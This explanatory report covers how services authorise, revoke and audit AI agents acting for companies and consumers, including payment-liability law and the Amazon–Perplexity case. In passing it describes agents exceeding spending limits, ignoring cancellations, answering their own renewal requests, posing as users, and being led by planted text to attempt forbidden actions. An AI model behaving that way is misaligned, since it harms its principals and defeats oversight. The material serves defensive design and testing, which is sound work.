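### A cut-off and a barrier at each service

Khan's gate controls one agent's actions. Zhu and Wang deal with a job that has spread across several services, and their remedy works on the original grant from which all the job's permissions derive. Applied to the Northfield job, it has four steps:

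1. The system that records grants retires the company's grant and moves on to a new number. From this cut-off onwards, nobody can issue or widen a permission under the old number.
2. Each service that could carry out part of the job puts up a barrier at the last point where it can still refuse an action. The barrier rejects any action that relies on the old number, including one that has been waiting in a queue.
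3. Each service accounts for everything it accepted under the old number before its barrier went up.
4. The services reconcile the work that they passed to one another. Every handoff has its own identifier and must have ended in acceptance, refusal or expiry.

The barriers are necessary because the cut-off only prevents new permissions and doesn't stop a payment that a service has already queued. The reconciliation deals with work in transit, because two services can each correctly report that they have nothing left to do while a message is travelling between them.

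A program that works for several principals needs more care. Suppose the program that processes the queue also serves a second company. Shutting it down would interrupt that company's payments, but leaving it running might let Northfield's leftover work continue. Under Zhu and Wang's rules, a piece of work may continue only if another current grant is enough to authorise it on its own, and the system must switch the work to that grant in a single step.

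The procedure ends in one of three verdicts. "Quiescent" means every listed service has its barrier in place and has accounted for its earlier work, so no later action can rely on the old grant. "Not quiescent" means there is evidence that something is still live, such as an open task. "Indeterminate" means evidence is missing or contradictory, perhaps because a service hasn't replied. Waiting doesn't improve a verdict, so a service that has been silent for a week still leaves it indeterminate. A quiescent verdict doesn't reverse earlier actions, such as payments made before the barrier.

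Zhu and Wang tested the idea with a worker program that scheduled an action, acknowledged a cancellation, and then tried to carry out the action anyway.

| What the controller did besides cancelling | Cases | Result of the late action |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | Accepted in both |
| Cut-off only | 1 | Accepted |
| Cut-off and barrier | 2 | Refused in both |
| Cut-off and barrier, then a restart | 1 | Refused |
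| Cut-off and barrier, with an attempt by a program that had loaded the old records | 1 | Refused |

Since the action and the order of events were the same in the first three rows, the barrier explains the refusals. These seven cases are part of a set of 17, and all 17 came out as planned. A separately written checker also rejected all 44 altered records of the tests.

Zhu and Wang wrote both the cases and the expected results, so the perfect score shows that their program follows their design. Everything ran locally, and the "actions" were harmless entries in a file. They didn't measure what happens after a token is revoked or a process exits, so that part of the counterexample rests on reasoning. The counterexample still shows that the signals don't prove an agent's work has stopped, because it needs only one possible sequence of events, but it doesn't show how often such sequences occur.

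The guarantee behind a quiescent verdict holds only if someone has listed every service the job could reach and every barrier works. If one service offers no barrier and no way to ask about unfinished work, the verdict may stay indeterminate permanently. A payments service can prevent this by letting customers see everything it has accepted but not yet carried out under a delegation, and by rechecking the delegation as it sends each payment.

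### How long a revoked token keeps working

Many services never find out that a token has been revoked. They check the issuer's signature and the expiry time, which they can do without contacting anyone, and accept the token until it expires. If an agent takes r actions a minute and its token has L minutes left when it is revoked, the agent can take up to r × L more actions. At 10 actions a minute, that is up to 10 more actions for each minute left on the token.

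| Token lifetime | Most actions after revocation | Average, if revocation comes at a random moment | New tokens needed per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 600 | 300 | 24 |
| 15 minutes | 150 | 75 | 96 |
| 5 minutes | 50 | 25 | 288 |
| 1 minute | 10 | 5 | 1,440 |

The worst case is when the company revokes a token just after the agent receives it. All these figures assume that the issuer also refuses to renew the token. Agents often hold a refresh token, a longer-lived credential that they exchange for new access tokens. If the company revokes only the current access token, the agent can get another, and the exposure has no limit.

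Short token lifetimes make agents depend more on the issuer. If the issuer is offline for ten minutes, every agent with a 5-minute token has to stop, while about five in six agents with 60-minute tokens can carry on.

A count of actions also says little about the damage, since even a 1-minute token leaves time to replace Northfield's account number.

A short token lifetime does not reveal that an agent is unattended, because software renews the tokens. The agent can still present a new token months after its owner has left.

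### Asking the issuer or waiting for a notice

Instead of relying on expiry, the payments service can check the token with the issuer before each action. It then refuses the next request from an agent that has lost its permission. Each check requires a network call, so an agent that takes 10 actions a minute generates 600 calls an hour, and the issuer can see whenever the agent uses the service. When the issuer doesn't respond, the service has to refuse all agents or accept tokens it can't check. Caching each response for 30 seconds reduces the number of calls but lets the same agent take up to five actions after revocation.

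The issuer can instead notify services when it revokes something. The Shared Signals Framework is a standard for these notices, which the issuer can send or the service can collect. Notification takes far fewer messages, but it works only if each notice reaches every machine that makes decisions.

Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, break the process into six stages:

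1. The issuer records the revocation.
2. It queues a notice.
3. The receiver acknowledges the notice.
4. The receiver stores it.
5. Every gateway that checks requests starts to enforce it.
6. No action gets through any of those gateways.

In their main experiment, Liu and colleagues had two receivers each pass revocation notices on to four gateways, then used a network rule to cut one receiver off from its gateways. That receiver still acknowledged and stored the notice, so the issuer saw nothing wrong. Its four gateways did not get the notice, and 112 of 225 test calls took effect after the revocation. When the researchers removed the fault and the notice reached all the gateways, no test calls took effect after the revocation.

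Liu and colleagues had assigned exactly 112 calls to the four isolated gateways, so the result of 112, just under half, followed from the layout and doesn't indicate how often notices fail in practice. They demonstrated that the first four stages can succeed while half the system doesn't apply the revocation. They also prove that nobody who sees only those four stages can tell this from a complete success.

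A real agent produced the same pattern. In 20 runs where the notice reached the gateways, they refused all 31 of the agent's later calls. In 20 runs where it didn't, the agent made 344 more calls, and 145 changes to files or databases went through.

A payments service that receives notices should therefore have each of its servers confirm that it is enforcing a revocation before telling the company that the agent has lost access. Short token lifetimes limit what the agent can do if a notice is lost. If the token lasts 5 minutes, the agent can take at most 50 more actions.

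*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes a version number for each pair of principal and agent. The number goes up whenever the agent's actual authority changes, and a service refuses any request authorised under an earlier number. Raising the number once can invalidate many outstanding permissions, including some that nobody remembers issuing. The service still has to learn the current number, so it has the same choice between asking for it and waiting to be notified.

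The payments service can reasonably rely on notices and 5-minute tokens for reading and routine payments, and check with the issuer every time an agent tries to change a supplier's account number. These changes are rare, so the extra calls add almost no overhead.

### A routine for the service

All of these methods need somebody to withdraw the permission, and an unattended agent may have nobody left to do so. The service therefore needs a routine that works when the principal does nothing.

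Finding unattended agents starts at registration. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends recording an owner, a business purpose and the permitted tools before issuing any credential. The payments service should ask for a named person and a deputy, because a shared address such as "accounts@" can keep receiving mail after everyone who knew about the agent has left. It should also record which agent started each helper so it can find the helpers later.

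Each delegation then comes up for renewal, perhaps every three months for an agent that pays invoices and once a year for one that only reads price lists. The delegation ends unless its owner confirms that the agent is still needed and that its scope is still right. Reminders can be automatic, but automatic renewal would defeat the purpose. The renewal request also has to reach a person, because an agent with access to the finance manager's mailbox could answer the email itself.

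Between renewals, the service can search its own records for likely strays:

- agents whose owner's account has closed or whose owner's email bounces
- helpers whose parent agent has stopped
- agents that are still active after their task has ended
- credentials that nobody has used for months, since a thief could still use them

A month-old confirmation isn't enough for high-risk acts. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) describes a design in which a person signs the agent's mandate with a passkey and the agent has a separate credential that the service can revoke by itself. When the agent attempts a listed sensitive action, the person's device shows her a summary of that action. Her approval covers only that action, and nobody can reuse it. This is good evidence that someone who can unlock her device is present and agrees. It doesn't show that she still works for the company, so the company has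 to tell the service when she leaves, and if anything looks odd, the service should ask the deputy.

The last part of the routine is what to do when nobody answers. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* distinguishes four states for an agent: registered, active, suspended and retired. Suspension is useful because the service can reverse it if the owner was only on holiday. A payments service might proceed like this, with the periods adjusted to the risk:

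1. On the day a renewal or a live approval fails, it refuses all high-risk acts and contacts the owner and the deputy directly.
2. After seven days without an answer, it suspends the agent. It stops accepting the agent's tokens and those of its helpers, and holds any payments still in the queue.
3. If someone at the company then comes forward, the service verifies her authority and asks her to make a new delegation.
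4. After 30 more days, it retires the agent. It deletes the credentials but keeps the records, which somebody will need if a payment turns out to be wrong and the question becomes who is liable.

Suspending an agent can also do harm, for example if the agent pays the company's taxes. At registration, the company can list which payments should continue during a suspension and until what date. A live principal has then authorised those payments, and the service doesn't have to guess what an absent one would want.

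The service must also decide who may stop an agent. *The Law of Stop* (2026) warns that an agent may obey a stop command without checking whether the sender is authorised to give it. A rival who could suspend the bookkeeping agent with one email could delay the company's payments for days. But if the service demands full proof of authority first, an employee who notices the agent misbehaving at night may be unable to stop it. The payments service could let any verified employee of the company suspend the agent. It would then notify the owner immediately and allow only the owner or the deputy to restart the agent.

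## Assigning responsibility for an action the service let through

Suspending an agent doesn't recover money it has already paid out. That loss may fall on the principal, the bank, the service or the company that runs the agent. Who bears it depends partly on how far the law treats access as authority, and legal rules differ on this. Under some rules, a person is responsible for whatever happens through access she gave away, while under others, whether she agreed to the particular payment is a separate question.

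Much of payments law protects only consumers, so a private purchase is an easier first example. Suppose the finance manager gives her shopping agent at home her debit card details and tells it to spend at most €500 on oak boards. The agent pays €900, and her bank's identity check succeeds.

### The €900 payment under Regulation E

In the United States, Regulation E covers electronic transfers from consumers' accounts. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1005.2 Definitions* defines an unauthorised transfer as one that someone other than the consumer initiates without actual authority. The Federal Reserve's parallel text in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, adds that the consumer must receive no benefit from the transfer. It also excludes transfers by anyone to whom the consumer gave the access device (the card, code or other means of access), unless the consumer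 has told the bank that this person's transfers are no longer authorised.

She may be liable for more than the €500 she authorised. Under the official comment on the rule (CFPB, 2016), a consumer who gives a relative or co-worker an access device and authority to make transfers is fully liable if that person exceeds the authority, unless the consumer has notified the bank. If the same rule covers her agent, she bears the whole €900. Telling the agent or its operator to stop would not have protected her, because the notice has to reach the bank.

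It is less clear that an agent fits the rule. Regulation E defines a "person" as a natural person or an organisation, and software is neither. A court could treat the company that runs the agent as the person who received her card details, in which case the comment applies and she pays. Or it could treat the agent as her tool, in which case she initiated the transfer herself, it was never unauthorised, and she still pays. She also has the boards, which are a benefit.

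The rule defines an access device as something the consumer may use to initiate transfers. If only the agent can use the token, the exception for furnished devices may not apply, which would weaken the bank's case for charging her.

The classification matters because her liability for an unauthorised transfer is usually small. She generally owes at most $50 if she reports a lost or stolen card within two business days of learning about it, and at most $500 if she reports it later, although she can owe more if she leaves an unauthorised transfer on her statement unreported for 60 days. eCFR's *§ 1005.6 Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers* lets the bank charge her only if it has made certain disclosures. If the transfer involved an access device, she must also have accepted the device, and the bank must have provided a way to identify her as the person it was issued to. US law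 also makes the bank prove that a disputed transfer was authorised. For the €900 payment, however, the bank may only need to prove that she gave the agent her card details.

### The same payment under Article 72

Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive (PSD2), a payment is authorised only if the payer has consented to it in the form she agreed with her bank. If she denies having authorised it, Article 72 requires the bank to show that the payment was authenticated, accurately recorded and unaffected by a technical fault. Even then, the bank's record that someone used the payment instrument does not necessarily prove by itself that she authorised the payment. The article therefore distinguishes authentication from authorisation, although "not necessarily" still allows a court to find the record convincing alongside other facts.

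Whether the bank must refund the €900 payment depends largely on what she and the bank agreed. If the bank's terms treat her card details plus a code from her phone as consent, the bank can argue that she authorised €900 in the agreed form, and that the €500 limit concerns only her and her agent. If the bank had agreed to accept the agent's payments up to €500, this one lacks her consent, and the bank would normally have to refund her by the end of the next business day. The refund would cover all €900, because the directive deals with the transaction as a whole, but she would still have to pay Northfield for any boards she kept.

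The bank could reply that the customer was grossly negligent in giving her card details to an agent. If it proved this, she could bear the whole loss of an unauthorised payment. But if the bank hadn't required strong customer authentication, which combines two independent proofs such as a password and a phone, she would bear none of the loss unless she had acted fraudulently. Under Regulation E, by contrast, carelessness does not raise a US consumer's share of the loss from an unauthorised transfer, but she is responsible for transfers made by anyone she gave access to.

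She might be entitled to a refund under PSD2 even if the payment was authorised. Article 76 covers some payments made through the seller, such as card payments, if the authorisation didn't state the exact amount and the sum was more than the payer could reasonably have expected.

| Question | Regulation E | PSD2 |
|---|---|---|
| Who made the payment? | Untested: the consumer through a tool, or the agent's operator as a person she gave access | Untested: whether the agent's action can express her consent |
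| Does giving the agent access count against her? | Yes, until she notifies the bank | Not automatically, but the bank may allege gross negligence (untested for agents) |
| Does a record of a valid card or token settle the dispute? | It helps the bank if she gave the agent that card or token | Not necessarily |
| Can she recover only the €400 excess? | The rule has no provision for this | The refund covers the whole transaction; a partial refund is untested |
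| Who probably bears the loss? | The consumer, €900 | The consumer or the bank, €900, depending on the agreed form of consent |

Legislators wrote both sets of rules before consumers had shopping agents. The EU is replacing much of PSD2 with a Payment Services Regulation, and Parliament and the Council reached a provisional agreement on it in November 2025. The Commission's original proposal kept the rule about recorded use. The new regulation will apply only after a transition period, so each member state's version of PSD2 still covers payments made in 2026.

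Businesses get less protection. Regulation E doesn't cover the company's account at all, and PSD2 lets a bank and a business customer agree that Article 72 won't apply. Many business transfers in the US fall under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that the states have adopted. Under Article 4A, a payment order can bind the company even though nobody authorised it, if the bank and the company have agreed on a commercially reasonable security procedure and the bank follows it in good faith. This comes close to treating anyone who passes the security check as authorised to make the payment. The bank must also have complied with any written instruction from the company restricting its payment orders, so a €500 limit that the company gives the bank in writing can protect it in a way that the same limit in the agent's prompt can't.

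### Stolen, steered and forgotten agents

The €900 payment came from an over-scoped agent. The consumer's position is much better if a thief instead copies the card details from the agent's operator and uses them directly. She never gave the thief access, and under the official comment on Regulation E, a transfer is unauthorised if the person who made it obtained the device through fraud or robbery. PSD2 would also normally require the bank to refund her.

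When a forged web page steers a consumer's genuine agent into paying, it is harder to decide who bears the loss than when her card is stolen. She gave the agent her card details, and the attacker never obtained them. The transfer is unauthorised under Regulation E if a court decides that the attacker initiated it. If the court decides that the agent did, she may have to bear a loss that she might not have borne had her card been stolen.

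Under Regulation E, liability for an unattended agent's transfers again depends on notice. A consumer who stopped using an agent two years ago but never told her bank may still be liable for them. In the EU, she could argue that her old consent didn't cover the new payment, and the bank would need more than the agent's working credential to rebut this.

### When the user permits an agent and the website doesn't

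A website may refuse to deal with an agent even though its customer has given the agent permission. The leading dispute concerns Comet, a browser from the AI company Perplexity with an optional agent named the Assistant. The Ninth Circuit's *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* (2026) describes how it works on Amazon's store:

1. The user asks the Assistant to find a product.
2. The Assistant takes screenshots in the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers.
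3. The servers reply with instructions for navigating the site.
4. The browser on the user's computer exchanges data with Amazon. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly.

Amazon had told Perplexity that its agents were not welcome. Perplexity chose not to have Comet's user-agent string show when an agent was active, a signal that would have let Amazon block the agent. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking, and a similar Californian law.

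Amazon had a strong precedent in its case against Perplexity. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that the Ninth Circuit held in 2016, in a case between Facebook and Power Ventures, that a platform may revoke a third party's access even if users have shared their credentials with that party. In March 2026, a district court barred Perplexity's Assistant from Amazon's store while Amazon's case continued. It found strong evidence that Perplexity entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon".

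The Ninth Circuit lifted the ban on 4 August because it held that Perplexity had probably not accessed Amazon's computers. It did not rule that the user's permission overrides Amazon's. The CFAA punishes "whoever" accesses a computer without authorisation, which means a person, and the court considered the Assistant a tool, so the person who accessed Amazon was the user. In the Facebook case, the judges had simply assumed that Power Ventures had access. The court also reads ambiguities in the CFAA against liability because the Act is mainly a criminal law. It noted that Amazon's reading could expose users to prosecution for helping Perplexity.

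The court left open whether Perplexity could be liable under other laws, or under the CFAA if different facts showed that it controlled the Assistant so closely that Perplexity itself was entering Amazon's servers. In a footnote, the court added that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service.

Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*), but on 10 September the court left the ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Amazon then filed an amended complaint that relies more on contract law. At a November hearing, the district judge indicated that at least one claim, about tinkering by Perplexity's own employees, might be viable (Eslinger, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*, 2026). The latest ruling, reported on 1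 December, removed part of the amended suit but allowed the claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed, though Amazon still has to prove them (Eslinger, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*, 2026).

The August ruling does not cover whether a user authorised a particular purchase. If the Assistant spends €900 instead of €500, the user could still dispute the order, even if she was the one who accessed the shop. A shop that treats the access as proof that she authorised the order mistakes admission for authorisation.

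### The case for a right to delegate

Amazon argues that a business may choose which intermediaries it deals with. When it blocked Muse, Meta's AI assistant, in September, it compared such agents to food delivery apps and online travel agencies, which it said should operate openly and respect a provider's decision not to take part. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) also reports Amazon's more specific complaints that Muse doesn't identify itself, appears to store customers' credentials, and bypasses the shop's personalised pages. Meta had said at launch that Muse can use passwords and payment details from secure storage without seeing them.

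Perplexity says the dispute is about users' right to choose their own AI. In The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*, the company suggests that Amazon's real objection is that agents don't look at advertisements. Both companies have money at stake, since Amazon launched its own agent products in 2025. The Ninth Circuit thought Amazon's evidence of security risks was weak. Only one of the risks Amazon's expert listed involved a shopping site, and that site wasn't Amazon's.

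In *Delegation Rights*, Zhang and Xu (2026) make a more careful case for the user. They define a delegation right as an account holder's authority to have an automated proxy use privileges she already has. She must be able to revoke that authority. The agent must act as her representative, not as a new account owner, and can't do anything she may not do herself. The right concerns only whether she has to use the account manually, so it gives the agent's maker no claim of its own against the platform.

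Their economic argument is about investment. If a platform can block any agent, users and agent makers risk losing whatever they spend on making agents work there, so they spend too little. Zhang and Xu model the bargaining with the Shapley value, which gives each party the average of what it adds across every order in which the parties could join. In a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose automated shopping is worth €90 when the user, the agent's maker and the platform cooperate:

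- If the platform can block the agent, no two parties can produce anything without the third, and each gets €30.
- If a protected right lets the user and the agent's maker produce €60 without the platform's cooperation, those two get €40 each and the platform gets €10.

Suppose the user improves her instructions, which adds €6 to the total. In the first case, she keeps €2 of that. In the second, she keeps €3 if the better instructions also add €6 to what she and the agent's maker can produce without the platform, so she has more reason to improve them.

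A protected right also has drawbacks, because the agent's maker doesn't bear all the harm its agent may do to the platform or to other users. Zhang and Xu favour certified delegation, under which a platform couldn't refuse an agent just for being automated if the agent met verifiable requirements on authorisation, revocation, auditing, request rates, data use and security. The platform could still refuse any other agent. Certified delegation reduced losses in their simulations, but these used illustrative values and don't estimate the losses in any real dispute. Zhang and Xu accept that platform control may be better where privacy or harm to third parties matters most.

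The argument is convincing against a blanket ban on automation, but it doesn't justify an agent concealing what it is, because a platform can't audit an agent it can't recognise. However, a shop that blocks every agent that identifies itself gives agents a reason to pose as their users, which makes the shop's logs less useful.

Certification would also leave the €900 payment unresolved unless the certified authorisation included the amount. The user is free to spend €900 on Amazon, so the agent has exceeded her instructions but not her privileges.

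### Apparent authority

The seller may want to hold the principal to the order. Suppose the company's bookkeeping agent is allowed to order up to €500 of boards from Northfield and orders €900 worth. In agency law, the agent has no actual authority for that order, because the company never gave it any. The company may still be bound if the agent had apparent authority. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of US common law, requires that the third party reasonably believe the agent has authority and that this belief be traceable to something the principal said or did. An agent can't create apparent authority just by claiming to have authority.

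A passed identity check could help to meet both conditions, but its weight depends on what the credential shows about the principal.

- If Northfield has only verified a web signature, it knows an address that belongs to the agent's operator. The company has told Northfield nothing, so the check is very weak evidence.
- If the company registered the agent's key with Northfield as its purchasing agent and mentioned no limit, that registration is the company's own act. Northfield could reasonably accept a €900 order for the usual boards, especially if the company had paid for similar orders before.
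- If the agent's token states a €500 limit, Northfield can't reasonably believe that the agent may spend €900. A purchase mandate with the buyer's signature and a clear limit would have the same effect.

A service that ignores a stated limit on an agent's authority loses most of its argument that it relied on the agent appearing to be authorised. The same applies if the service asks no questions about a request odd enough to call for them. For example, an agent's registration as a purchasing agent wouldn't make it reasonable for the service to accept a new bank account number from that agent.

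Apparent authority can outlast actual authority. If the company stops using its agent but doesn't tell Northfield, the company may still be bound by an order that Northfield had no reason to doubt. Northfield does have reason to doubt an order once the agent's owner has failed to answer a renewal request or her email has started to bounce.

How far these rules apply to AI agents is untested. According to a comment in the 2006 *Restatement*, computer programs can't be agents in the legal sense and are instruments of the people who use them. The Ninth Circuit similarly described the Assistant as a tool. Treating an AI agent as a tool could be worse for the principal than applying agency law, because a tool has no authority to exceed and a court might attribute everything it does to its user. A court could also apply apparent authority by analogy. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act,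 which most US states have adopted, a party can use any evidence to show that an electronic message was someone's act, including evidence of how well a security procedure works. A passed identity check is therefore relevant evidence, but the Act doesn't make it conclusive.

The method of payment can also affect how responsibility is decided. US credit card law counts a use as unauthorised only if the person using the card had no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder received no benefit. If the €900 had been charged to a credit card, the dispute could have depended on what the finance manager had led others to believe about her agent.

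### What the record must hold

All these rules depend on facts that somebody has to prove months later. Suppose the service's log contains only "finance-manager paid €900". She may have clicked the button herself, her agent may have exceeded its limit, a forged page may have steered the agent, or a thief may have used her cookie. The entry would be identical in all four cases, although different parties could bear the loss. Under Article 72, such a record also may not prove authorisation by itself.

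A useful record needs six fields, which the service should fill in when it makes the decision.

| Field | Entry for the €900 payment | What it helps to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | The agent's own identifier, its operator and the credential it used | Whether the request came through the agent, the user's own session or some other software |
| Principal | The finance manager, and the evidence that linked the agent to her | Who may be bound, and whether she did anything to create that appearance |
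| Delegation | A copy of the terms in force: oak boards, at most €500, with the expiry date and the time of the last revocation check | Whether the agent had actual authority, and what limit the service could see |
| Request | Pay Northfield €900, with the account number and time, exactly as received | What the agent asked for, as opposed to what it later reported |
| Decision | Allowed without asking her | Whether the service acted alone or a person approved the payment |
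| Reason | The rule and its version: token valid, scope includes payments, no check on the amount | Whether the delegation was too broad or the service failed to apply it |

Biometric Update's *Agents are going rogue* calls for similar evidence about the agent: which one is acting, who authorised it, what authority it has and where that authority came from. A dispute over an action the service let through also requires the last two fields, because the service's conduct is in question. In this example, the reason field shows that the service had the €500 limit on file and never compared it with the request. That will embarrass the service, but without this field it couldn't show in other cases that it had applied the limits correctly.

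If a person approved the action, the service should also keep the text she saw, because an approval of "payment to Northfield" is weaker evidence than an approval of "€900 to Northfield, €400 above your limit". It should record refused requests too, since an agent that tried three times to pay €900 before splitting the sum into two payments was probably not making a simple mistake.

The principal may distrust a record that only the service wrote and stored. The service can reduce that distrust by immediately sending her a copy of each consequential decision through a channel the agent can't edit. It also has to keep the record for as long as she can dispute the action. Under PSD2, a payer has up to 13 months to report an unauthorised payment, so a bank that deletes its agent logs after 90 days may be able to show only that someone used her card.

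## Testing a service for the confusion

An auditor can look for the fault before it causes a wrong payment by sending the service requests that it should refuse. Every test should use a valid credential, because refusing a forged or expired one shows only that the identity check works. The auditor starts from a request that the service should allow, changes one fact other than the credential so that the service should refuse it, and checks whether it does.

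The tests below reuse the Northfield delegation, which lets the bookkeeping agent pay at most €500 at a time and €1,200 in total until Friday at 17:00.

| What changes | Request | Expected result | Log entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Pay Northfield €420 on Tuesday | One payment of €420 | Allowed: payee, amount, total and date within the delegation |
| Action outside the delegation | Replace Northfield's account number | Refusal, number unchanged | Refused: delegation covers payments only |
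| Right action, wrong object | Pay €420 to Eastmoor, another of the company's suppliers | Refusal | Refused: payee not in the delegation |
| Limit exceeded | Pay Northfield €501 | Refusal | Refused: above the €500 limit |
| Delegation expired | Pay Northfield €420 on Friday at 17:01, with a token valid until 18:00 | Refusal | Refused: delegation ended at 17:00 |
| Principal removed | Pay Northfield €420 after the company has removed the agent's owner and deputy and named nobody else | Refusal | Refused: no current principal |
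| Request replayed | Send the permitted request again, unchanged | No second payment | Duplicate of an earlier request |
| Another agent reuses the session | The company's travel agent sends the €420 payment in the bookkeeping agent's session | Refusal | Refused: sender is not the agent that opened the session |

A service that takes admission for permission would carry out all eight requests.

The log entry matters because a service can refuse a request for the wrong reason. If the €501 payment fails because a fraud filter blocks the auditor's network address, the service may have no working limit, and the same payment could succeed from the agent's usual address. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) describes ScopeGate, a program that checks agents' calls and gives a named reason for each refusal, such as a tool missing from the policy, an account not on the approved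 list or an amount out of range. If the logged reason doesn't match the detail the auditor changed, some other check stopped the request, and the test has to be repeated with that check disabled.

### Setting up the tests

A script can send these requests, so the auditor doesn't need an AI model. Testing is safest on a copy of the service with the same code and rules. The auditor should create a new delegation for each test, because earlier payments would otherwise use up the €1,200 and cause unrelated refusals. The auditor should also check the ledger as well as the service's reply, since a service can make a payment and then return an error.

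Testing whether a service rejects an expired delegation requires a token that outlives the delegation. If both end at 17:00, the service can pass just by checking the token. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* notes that a token may still be valid after its task is complete. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CreepScope*, tested a late request in a simulated email job where Qwen2 7B, a small open model, chose the tools. An outdated instruction to send a message went through in all nine runs with lasting permissions, but in none of the three with permissions limited to a step. The shorter permissions didn't stop the model from finishing its required work, which it did in all 24 runs of the experiment. Yu and colleagues present this as a single reproducible case, not as evidence about other jobs or models.

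The wrong-object test needs two versions. One uses another supplier of the same company, as in the table, and the other uses an invoice that belongs to a different customer of the service. A service may stop an agent from acting on another customer's invoices and still let it pay any supplier its own company deals with.

Scanning the source code is a poor substitute for this test. *ABSENTIA* (2026) explains that the defect is a relation between a principal and a resource, so a scanner can't find it with a rule written once for a whole programming language. The scanners CodeQL and Semgrep found none of 30 known flaws of this kind. The paper's tool, which infers from each application's code what a function must guarantee, found 19, but only 51% of its reports were correct. In November 2025, a flaw of this kind exposed the identities of authors and reviewers for more than 10,000 submissions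 to ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference.

To test the limit, the auditor should try €500, then €501, then values that aren't sensible amounts. An early version of ScopeGate accepted NaN ("not a number"), a value that programs use for an undefined result. A rule that refuses anything greater than €500 lets NaN through, because a program never treats NaN as greater than any number. Mellafe Zuvic's corrected rule accepts an amount only if it is a finite number between zero and the limit.

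A service can also pass the replay test by recognising the duplicate and replying with the original result, as long as Northfield receives the money only once.

In the session test, the travel agent should have its own valid credential and borrow only the session. If the service recognises callers by the session cookie alone, it can't distinguish the two agents and will fail the test. The auditor should report this as a design fault, because a stricter rule about payments wouldn't fix it.

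### Permitted tasks and near-misses

The permitted payment at the top of the table must succeed. A service that refuses every request, perhaps because it is broken, would pass every test but this one. The auditor should send this payment shortly before each forbidden request, using the same credential, to show that the credential and the service were both working.

A near-miss is a forbidden request that differs from a permitted one in a single field. Many services would refuse a request to pay €9,000 to a stranger under an expired delegation, but the refusal wouldn't show which of the three problems caused it. If a service pays Northfield €500 but refuses to pay €501, it must have compared the amount with the limit.

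Tests also need names that almost match the right ones. The 48 altered calls in Mellafe Zuvic's fixed test set included some with extra spaces, different capitals or lookalike letters, and ScopeGate allowed none of the 48. A payments service could confuse two suppliers named Northfield and Northfield Joinery if it compares only the beginning of the name.

When a live agent sends the requests, the auditor should count the requests as well as the completed actions. If the agent never sends the forbidden request, the action won't happen, but the service hasn't been tested. This happened in Hossen's near-miss test with GPT-5.5, where the model detected the wrong account and submitted nothing.

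The auditor should count retries as well. Suppose an agent requests a forbidden payment in each of 20 runs, and the service refuses all 20 requests. The agent tries again in six of the runs, and two of the retries go through. A count of first attempts would show no failures, but two of the 20 runs ended with a payment that the company had forbidden. The auditor should report the number of runs, requests, refusals and completed actions, and say how many times the agent could retry.

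### How much a clean result proves

If a service's decision depends only on the request and the records it checks, an auditor learns more from trying a new case than from repeating the same test. Repetition is useful when something varies between runs, such as the agent's choices or which server handles the request.

Suppose the true chance of a failure in each run is p. The chance of seeing no failures in n independent runs is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual two-sided 95% interval, which Hossen also uses, leaves 2.5% at each end. Its upper limit is therefore the value of p for which (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.025, or

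p = 1 − 0.025^(1/n)

| Runs, all without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 71% |
| 10 | 31% |
| 30 | 12% |
| 70 | 5% |
| 368 | 1% |

Ten clean runs are therefore compatible with a service that fails almost one time in three. An auditor who only wants an upper limit on the failure rate can use a one-sided 95% bound, which is 26% after 10 clean runs and 4% after 70.

The same arithmetic applies to wrong refusals. Mellafe Zuvic reports that ScopeGate refused none of 10 harmless calls. If those calls were a random sample of a company's ordinary requests, ScopeGate might still wrongly refuse up to 31% of such requests.

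The 5% upper limit for 70 runs holds only if each run has the same chance of failure. If 60 of them test changes to account numbers and 10 test payments, the upper limit for payments is still 31%. Testing one forged invoice 70 times also gives little evidence about a different invoice.

Even a correct limit understates the risk from an attacker who adapts, because it covers only the attacks the auditor tried. Mellafe Zuvic reports an example from a companion test of how often planted text leads models to attempt forbidden actions. Given a crudely worded instruction, gemma-3-12b-it made no attempts in 70 trials, which gives an upper limit of about 5%. When the text presented the same action as necessary for the user's task, the model attempted it in 57% of trials. These were attempts in a sandbox, not failures of a service, but an auditor who had tried only the crude wording would have greatly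 underestimated how often the model could be led to attempt the action.

An attacker can also try many times. If each attempt independently has a 5% chance of success, an attacker who makes 50 attempts has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once.

A better test lets the attacker learn from refusals. Mellafe Zuvic had another model, GLM-5.2, read ScopeGate's reasons for refusing and try again over 40 rounds. ScopeGate refused all 29 unauthorised attempts. Of the other 11, nine were malformed and two were harmless calls that it allowed. The formula doesn't apply here because each attempt depended on the earlier ones, so Mellafe Zuvic claims only that this attacker failed within 40 rounds.

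### Measurements of deployed services

Most available measurements concern the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024. An MCP server is a program that offers agents tools for tasks such as searching a database or posting a message. The agent's software sends the server a request to use a tool, and the server carries it out, often with its own credentials. In that case, the database or messaging system receives the server's credentials but not the identity of whoever made the request.

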